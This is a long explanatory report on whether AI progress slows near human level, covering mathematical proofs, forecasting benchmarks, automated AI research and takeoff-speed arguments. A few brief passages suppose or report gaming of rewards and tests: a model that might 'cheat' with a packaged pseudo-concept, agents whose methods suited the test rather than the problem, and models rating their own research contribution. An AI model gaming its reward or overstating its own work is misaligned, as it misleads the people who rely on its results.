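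OpenAI's announcements of 26 October went further and included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about the limits of fast algorithms. Computer scientists have built hundreds of papers on this hypothesis. The company released the disproof for experts to study, but not the 1,147-page proof of its third claim, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. Only the committee holding that proof can check it, so the claim shouldn't yet count as evidence for either view.

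### Choosing the questions

Toby Ord accepts that the unit-distance disproof was impressive and connected two areas of mathematics nobody had known to be related. But he thinks proofs are only part of the subject. In the interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he points out that there are infinitely many statements to prove, so someone has to decide which are interesting. He places the invention of new concepts, as when Claude Shannon created information theory, above choosing what to prove. In July 2026 he saw no sign of that kind of creativity in AI systems.

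This matters for the slowdown view because no program can check whether a question is interesting or a concept is deep. If models passed human level in proving theorems by training on checked answers, that training may not have helped them with the rest of a mathematician's work, where they would still depend on human examples.

Mathematicians' reactions to the Navier–Stokes proof give Ord some support. Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from its 166 pages. A human proof of the same theorem would probably have included ideas that others could use elsewhere. The AI's proof may also contain such ideas, but it could be hard to understand because of how the model writes.

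The best reply to Ord is that concepts can be checked, though slowly and indirectly, because a good definition makes theorems easier to prove. A developer could let a model add definitions to a Lean library and reward it for how much they shortened later proofs. The model might cheat by inventing a "concept" that merely packages one long proof, so the reward would have to depend on theorems the model had not seen. Even then, the check would miss concepts that are valuable because they open a new subject, as Shannon's did, since the theorems they help prove don't exist yet.

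Models may also have begun to choose questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems in the October release were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked. Ord accepts that machines may one day take over these abilities too, but he expects that each time they master one layer of skill, another will appear behind it.

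## Forecasting world events: approaching the best human forecasters

If AI progress slows near human level anywhere, forecasting is a likely place for it. A computer can check a finished Lean proof right away, but nobody can score a forecast of next year's election until next year. The result is also noisy, because luck can make a careless forecast right or a careful one wrong. In addition, people publish their own forecasts, which a model can copy.

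### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. If *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)².

A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't pay. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.25. In general, when the true chance is *p*, the average score is

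*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term (*f* − *p*)² is the forecaster's own error. The rest is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, so even perfect forecasts have an average score above zero.

### From the public to the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with questions about future events. Half of the questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program uses databases to generate the other half, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent.

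*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, on 200 questions. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 (95 percent interval 0.076 to 0.116) and the public's scored 0.121 (0.101 to 0.141). The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 (0.099 to 0.146), about the same as the public. It was given the crowd's forecast on the market questions, and the best model without that help scored 0.136.

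Later models answered different questions, so the Institute began adjusting scores for difficulty. By October 2025 the public had fallen from second place to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The superforecasters scored 0.081 on the adjusted scale and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The leading models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a January 2026 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected the same month.

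AI systems may have matched the best human forecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that equally good forecasters would often show a gap at least as large as the one observed by chance. This doesn't prove that the system is as good as the superforecasters, since noisy data can hide a real gap.

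The distance to the superforecasters shrank as follows:

| System | Date | Behind the superforecasters by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.020 |
| Grok 4.20 (preview) | October 2025 | 0.017 |
| Cassi's system | May 2026 | no detectable gap |

In the 2024 test, the public was 0.025 behind the superforecasters. If the adjusted scale preserves that difference, the public was halfway between GPT-4 and the superforecasters. Models gained 0.030 in the 23 months they took to catch up with the public and overtake it, or about 0.016 a year. If Cassi's system is level with the superforecasters, models gained the remaining 0.020 in 15 months, also 0.016 a year.

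The match is partly luck. Nearly all of the later gain came after October 2025, and Cassi's system is specialised, combining several models with its own research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems and predicts they will match top humans by the end of 2026. If a general model did so in December, the second stretch would have taken 22 months, at a rate of 0.011 a year. That would be a modest slowdown, and the original extrapolation would have been almost exactly right.

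The human side of the comparison is weak too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' results date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute also concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The outdated results could favor either side. Superforecasters can now use AI for their research, which should make them better than they were in 2024. But the adjustment measures everyone's market forecasts against the market price of the day, so if markets have become more accurate since 2024, newer AI systems face a tougher standard than the superforecasters did.

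### Fresh human opponents

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested bots against people more directly, by pitting a team of the best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams are equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported quarterly scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, with intervals of roughly ten points either way. In spring 2026, it reported a score of −1.25 on 99 questions, with an interval of −4.87 to 2.37.

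The bots made no visible progress for a year, then closed almost the whole gap with the Pros by the next contest. This was faster than Metaculus (2026) had expected in February 2026, when it projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot without a large company's backing, in under 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. The bot beat hundreds of entrants, including four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Other AIs came second and fifth.

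One season is weak evidence that AI can beat the best humans. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the winner of a large tournament has usually been lucky as well as skilled. Luck can matter a lot even over many questions. In Metaculus's spring results, the leading Pro averaged 25.3 points over 99 questions and the bot in tenth place averaged 20.5, yet their 95 percent intervals overlapped. The Cup also rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth for as long as possible, which favors a bot that can update every day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such results to exhibition matches. Still, an AI came third in the previous Cup, so the win wasn't a complete outlier.

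### Copying the crowd

A model can score well without adding any information to the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench gives competitors the market price, which is in effect that forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market price and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and constant answers of 50 percent score 50. On market questions in August 2026, the index looked like this:

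| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The Institute's test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better by copying the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were clearly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved, so a one-point lead over them means very little.

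A system that only copies the crowd can't improve beyond the crowd's level, as the slowdown view predicts. Much of the score of many entries seems to come from copying. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, found that the information general models add to the market price did not increase over two years. But the bots' gains against the Pros can't come from copying the Pros' forecasts, which the bots didn't have access to, although they might have found market prices on similar questions elsewhere.

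Cassi's system first makes its own forecast, then compares it with the market price. If the two differ widely, a model reviews the reasoning and may change the forecast. In January, this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, over half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

### Averaging and training on outcomes

Averaging several forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors, as it did for the chess models. xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from one model. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

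A model can also learn from what actually happened. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated. For each question the model saw news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability, and received minus its Brier score as a reward. On 1,265 later questions the results were:

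| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Training and averaging together closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the market. With both, the small model outperformed a much larger one but still forecast less accurately than the market.

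Training on noisy outcomes can make a model's forecasts overconfident, a problem that doesn't arise with checked mathematical answers. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and a model makes two attempts, forecasting 90 percent and 100 percent. The 100 percent forecast scores 0.01 better the nine times in ten that the event happens and 0.19 worse the one time it doesn't, so 90 percent is the better forecast on average. But standard reinforcement learning divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Each small gain then counts as much as the large loss, which pushes the model towards 100 percent. Turtel and colleagues found that 39 percent of forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 100 percent with the standard method, compared with 8 percent without the division.

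Other projects have had similar success. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training on about 10,000 resolved questions made the open model gpt-oss-120b marginally better than the leading general models. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained their model to search for evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). A difference of 0.002 on so few questions could easily be chance, and both scores are slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. These studies show that outcomes are a usable training signal, but none of them shows that training on outcomes can make a model forecast better than the best people.

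### How much better could anyone be?

If scores level off in the next few years, it may be because events are too unpredictable, not because models have reached their own limit. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and there may be a similar limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast politics.

Suppose that 0.070 of the average ForecastBench score is unavoidable error, a number invented for illustration because nobody knows the real one. GPT-4's avoidable error was then 0.061 and GPT-4.5's was 0.031, so it halved in about two years. At that pace, the score would improve by about 0.015 in the next two years and 0.008 in the two after that. Progress would seem to fade near the superforecasters' score of 0.081, because most of the remaining error would be unavoidable. Faulty labels flattened the ImageNet curve in the same way.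 No system could beat the superforecasters by more than 0.011.

### Ord's claim about skills nobody can check

In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that recent leaps in AI were concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards. An AI learning to run a café profitably from such rewards would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He thinks there is little theory of how a system could become superhuman at skills without verifiable rewards.

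Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so forecasting can't refute him, but it shows that the check doesn't have to be fast. Developers can test a model on events that happened after its training data ends, instead of waiting for future ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes a fully automated way to turn old news reports into forecasting questions.

A café is harder because the owner's decisions change what happens. Researchers can score any number of forecasts against one election result, but a café's accounts show only what happened at the prices the owner actually charged. Forecasters face the same difficulty with conditional questions, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. According to Astral Codex Ten, an earlier test by the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones,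 and experts still think the systems are worse than top superforecasters. This is roughly where Ord would expect them to struggle. To study the problem, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what would have happened.

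## AI research: how models compare with human researchers

A program can score some AI research tasks, such as making code run faster, within minutes. For others, such as choosing which idea to pursue, it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Arguments about takeoff depend on how well AI does both kinds of task, because AI that is good at AI research could speed up its own improvement. So far, models have far surpassed skilled people on some of the scored tasks but do poorly on research questions without a score.

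### Work with a score

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model can repeatedly rewrite, run and time the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

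Anthropic calls this superhuman, but its human figure is for a skilled person with at most one working day, not for the best person with unlimited time. Someone who worked for a month would presumably get beyond a fourfold speedup, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how far. The speedup also depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed.

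Speedups multiply, so it makes sense to count them in doublings. Opus 4 achieved about 1.6 doublings, the researcher 2 and Mythos Preview 5.7. Models gained 4.1 doublings in 11 months, and nine-tenths of that gain came above the researcher's mark, so progress didn't stall there. Two results can't show whether it slowed, though, and under both views, models should pass human level easily when a task has an automatic score.

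Another Anthropic project looked more like research. A team of agents (models that can run code and take other actions by themselves) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. If the weak model got 60 percent of answers right and the strong one would get 80 percent, those results would mean reaching 64.6 percent and 79.4 percent.

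The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did, and used about $18,000 worth of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found methods that suited the test better than the underlying problem.

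### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that covers many tasks at once. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

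According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in earlier years.

The measure behaves strangely as a model approaches human level. Suppose that people succeed at 90 percent of tasks whatever their length, and that four successive versions of a model also succeed at 90 percent of one-hour tasks. Each version copes better with long tasks than the one before (these numbers are invented, but they follow METR's curve):

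| Version | *b* | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 90% | 47% | 8% | 9 hours |
| Second | 0.5 | 90% | 74% | 47% | 81 hours |
| Third | 0.25 | 90% | 84% | 74% | 6,561 hours |
| Fourth | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | no finite horizon |

The fourth version does exactly as well as people. Its success rate never falls to 50 percent, so it has no measurable horizon. Across the first three versions, the horizon grows ninefold and then 81-fold, to more than three years of full-time work. Yet on 100-hour tasks, the gains between versions shrink from 39 points to 27 and then 16. Someone who looked only at the last column would think progress sped up dramatically at human level, when the underlying success rates were levelling off.

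The shorter doubling time could therefore be partly an effect of the measure. It could also be real, since mathematics scores and Epoch's index sped up as well. One way to find out would be to follow the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, such as 100 hours. (If people themselves failed at most 100-hour tasks, a model that matched them would still have a finite horizon.)

That requires long tasks and people to time on them, and METR is running short of both. It estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what its existing tasks could measure. To measure a horizon of 81 hours, METR would need many tasks that each take a person two weeks or more. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

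A model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks may not be able to handle a research question that takes 16 hours, because a researcher often has to decide what would count as a good answer, while a program can be checked against its tests.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question and could not have seen the findings in its training data or online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

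One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike what it was designed to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, rented processors and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1 on the conference's scale, which runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

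Both graders thought the agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the graders' own early ideas. The agents did worse once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the tables project, the agent tried six approaches on small tests, rejected them all within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example". In the personas project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five.

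The agents could consult automated reviewers, most of which kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but otherwise made most of the same mistakes.

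These results place the agents below researchers who write good conference papers, but not necessarily below researchers in general. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit, and a capable doctoral student given six days might also have failed, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't compare the agents with one. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, though it is hard to attribute complaints about tiny, hand-picked datasets and conclusions that don't follow to taste.

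Two papers is a very small sample, and some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Anthropic has tested research judgement one decision at a time. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

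It is not very hard to beat people at moments chosen because they went wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview does better 64 percent of the time when the researcher goes wrong and 20 percent of the time otherwise, it would beat the researcher in at least half of all decisions only if people went wrong in more than two-thirds of them (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50). This calculation is rough, since a model that proposed the same strong move as the researcher might not count as better. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number because, if the Claude judge is reliable, it shows that models are improving at something like research judgement.

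### How much the laboratories delegate

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents had become more successful since January on tasks of several lengths, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

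An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without help. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. People may still do the planning, but the amount of text is a poor guide to this because a choice between two research programmes can fit in a sentence.

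Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

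*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's models rated their own contribution. The records may also be missing decisions that nobody wrote down, and researchers tend not to write down why they dropped an idea.

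A slightly better model could also produce a jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months if a large share of the work had been just below the line between AL3 and AL4.

Anthropic's success figures also require careful interpretation. In May, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26 percent six months earlier, again according to a Claude judge. One of these tasks was to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Although nobody knew the cause in advance, success was easy to recognize because the crashes stopped. Research questions like those Kirgis and colleagues used have no such signal.

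The best outside check came in November, when METR, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people at the company told METR that AI was mainly assisting research, not making fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

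Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in an internal Anthropic study from October spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, which suggests that people have become the bottleneck. The agents may need that input because the models lack judgement, but an agent also waits when its user is asleep or in a meeting.

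### Is research judgement a copied skill?

The slowdown view predicts that models will stop improving near the level of good researchers if they learn research judgement mainly by copying people. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data will slow automated AI research. Skills such as research taste take real-world experience to learn, and much of the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run yet. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training AI, finds that human expertise is already the main constraint. To make exercises on resisting attacks, for example, he needs top specialists in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire.

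Davidson is more optimistic. He argues that an AI that could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery would have a general way of learning, and would need only a little human data for each new skill. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of genius, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. It adds that models may learn research taste as they learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for a time, but says nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce it.

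The agents' failures seem to fit Reed's account better. The agents did well at what papers record, such as plausible hypotheses, literature reviews and standard experiments, but badly at what papers leave out, such as how long to persist with an idea after a bad result and when to throw away a week's work. Chess records similarly leave out the players' calculation. Kirgis and colleagues also suspect that learning from people led the agents to underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours, and so to misjudge their deadlines.

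Some of these results may have little to do with judgement. The agents lost track of instructions over several days, which is a memory problem. The next-step results also improved over five months, with no sign yet of levelling off. Models therefore seem to have partly learned research judgement from human examples and to be still within the human range, but there is too little evidence to show where their improvement will stop.

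Training models to do research might not depend on human examples for long. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research quality could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The automated reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many of the faults that the experts found. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

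To show that models had passed human level, researchers could repeat the shadow evaluations with people as well as agents. Both would get the same unpublished questions, the same six days and the same budget, and graders would not know who wrote which paper. Running this on many questions with each new generation of models would show how fast models are improving as well as how they compare with people.

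A cheaper test would measure research taste by how well models predict the results of experiments. A laboratory could list 50 experiments it might run, ask models and its best researchers which would help most, run all 50 and score the predictions. This wouldn't test the ability to think of experiments that aren't on the list, and running the bad ideas would use up computing power. But developers could also train models on the outcomes, which don't depend on human opinion. If models reached the level of good researchers, stopped improving, and then improved again after this training, that would be strong evidence for the slowdown view. If they passed the best researchers at a steady pace without it, that would be evidence against the view.

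## What each view implies for the speed of takeoff

On the slowdown view, models stop improving for a while once they do research about as well as good human researchers. This implies a slow takeoff only if three other things are true. The slowdown has to last, so no other training signal or learning method can take over soon. It also has to affect AI research, since a system stuck at human level in law but not in programming could still speed up its own development. And large numbers of human-level machines, working together at high speed, must not be able to find a way past human level.

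Whether the non-event view implies a fast takeoff is just as uncertain. Progress can be steady but slow, and the range of human ability can be wide. In chess, computers took about 49 years to cross it. A fast takeoff requires progress that is already fast or that accelerates, and whether it accelerates depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Many copies at human level

Cotton-Barratt uses his emulation argument to predict a slowdown near the level of the best human writers, and concludes that takeoff will probably be fairly slow. He expects several years of transformative growth, rather than weeks or months, before AI changes the world beyond recognition.

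Cotton-Barratt compared language models to a huge workforce of fairly expert people who are a bit drunk and can only work from home. In mid-2023, GPT-4 cost about ten cents per 750 words. A person typing 75 words a minute would need ten minutes to type that much, so GPT-4's labour cost about 60 cents an hour. He thought such a workforce could take over much of expert advice, management and perhaps software engineering, and that this might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He expected AI to take longer to become able to do research or to form and carry out ambitious plans, because people can't do either by following a script.

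All of this could happen while AI did each task no better than a person. Having many fast copies could make up for some of the missing quality. A company that ran 100,000 copies of a model at ten times human speed would get a million person-years of work every year. If it takes three million person-years of research to get from human level to far beyond it, the copies could finish in three years. This assumes that they can divide up the work and have enough computing power for their experiments. Adding researchers also wouldn't shorten a three-month training run.

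Cotton-Barratt's own route past human level, training new models on the products of longer thinking, also becomes fast once it works well. He calls it "the slow, boring path to superintelligence", but thinks it could eventually deliver centuries' worth of progress in a year.

### A plateau followed by a jump

Byrnes agrees that imitation has a ceiling at existing human knowledge, but he expects a very fast takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, even with training on checked answers. He expects a learning method closer to the human brain's to get there instead. His evidence that such a method exists is the brain, which evolution fitted to life on the savannah, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

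According to Byrnes, a method without imitation would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before it could do anything impressive, and whatever took it to human-level understanding would also take it further. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. A single training run might even cover the whole gap. By contrast, he says, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, assumes the gap would take millions of person-years.

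Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving.

People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that improvement gets much harder, but that AIs doing the research will add effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once somebody has found the right method, so he expects a fast takeoff even if no AI helps with the research.

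Byrnes's position is easy to confuse with the slowdown view. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he said he expected language models to plateau, but in June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines keep getting stronger but would never score above 50 percent on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter more, so superhuman mathematics is not evidence against his view. Better evidence would be a language model that founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, which he expects never to happen.

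A critic commenting on the 2025 post replied that chess and Go programs took many years to get through the human range, and that a new method would probably also appear first in a weak form. The critic expects developers would combine it with language models and run it on enormous amounts of hardware. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. The critic also expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card, somebody would use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

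The critic also estimated how much more computing power a program needs to cross the top of the human range, measuring ability in standard deviations among human players. A skilled player might be two standard deviations above the median, ahead of about 98 percent of players, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. For AlphaZero, each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly two to four standard deviations, so gaining the 5.5 between those two levels would take about 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, the critic expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near top human level, so the same gain would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 40,000, times as much.

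How long this takes depends on how much hardware the method needs when it first works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the method at first needs the largest clusters in the world, a 300-fold increase would take almost four years at that pace, and a 40,000-fold increase about seven. But if it first works on a single graphics card, a company that already owns 40,000 of them could make the 40,000-fold increase at once.

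Another commenter argued that evolution built the brain in small, useful steps, so the brain's method may consist of 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found a few of them might have a weak general AI and still face years of work. Byrnes answered that a partial version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was almost complete. The commenter also pointed out that people learn a great deal from other people. A brain-like machine might therefore slow down near human level for some of the same reasons as an imitator, even if it learned differently.

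Byrnes accepts a comparison of language models to the older Go programs and of the new method to AlphaGo. The critic thinks this undermines his scenario, because the older programs were already good amateurs when AlphaGo arrived. If the comparison holds, language models would automate much human work before the new method overtook them.

Nobody can test Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years, because it describes an undiscovered method. For the same reason, a slowdown in language models is not evidence against it.

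### Davidson's two handicaps

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson asks whether a shortage of human data would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without needing more hardware. He considers what would happen if AI reached human level in AI research and no different method was ready to replace the current one.

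He starts from the point when an AI company would make about as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. He thinks the two together might make ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because people and AIs are good at different things. He isn't worried about the amount of data, because better software reaches the same ability with less data and computing. But he expects two other problems to slow progress.

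One possible reason for a slowdown at human level is the human-quality ceiling, above which people can no longer supply better training data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. To produce better data than the best bankers can, an AI would have to think for a long time about each demonstration, which uses scarce computing power.

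Davidson calls the other problem the paradigm tax. Language models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. They understand the transformer, the network design they are built on, because they have trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, that material won't exist yet. The next model could train on the inventor's own papers, but it would learn much less from those few documents. AI might therefore be worse than human researchers at using techniques it invented, even if it matches them on techniques that humans developed.

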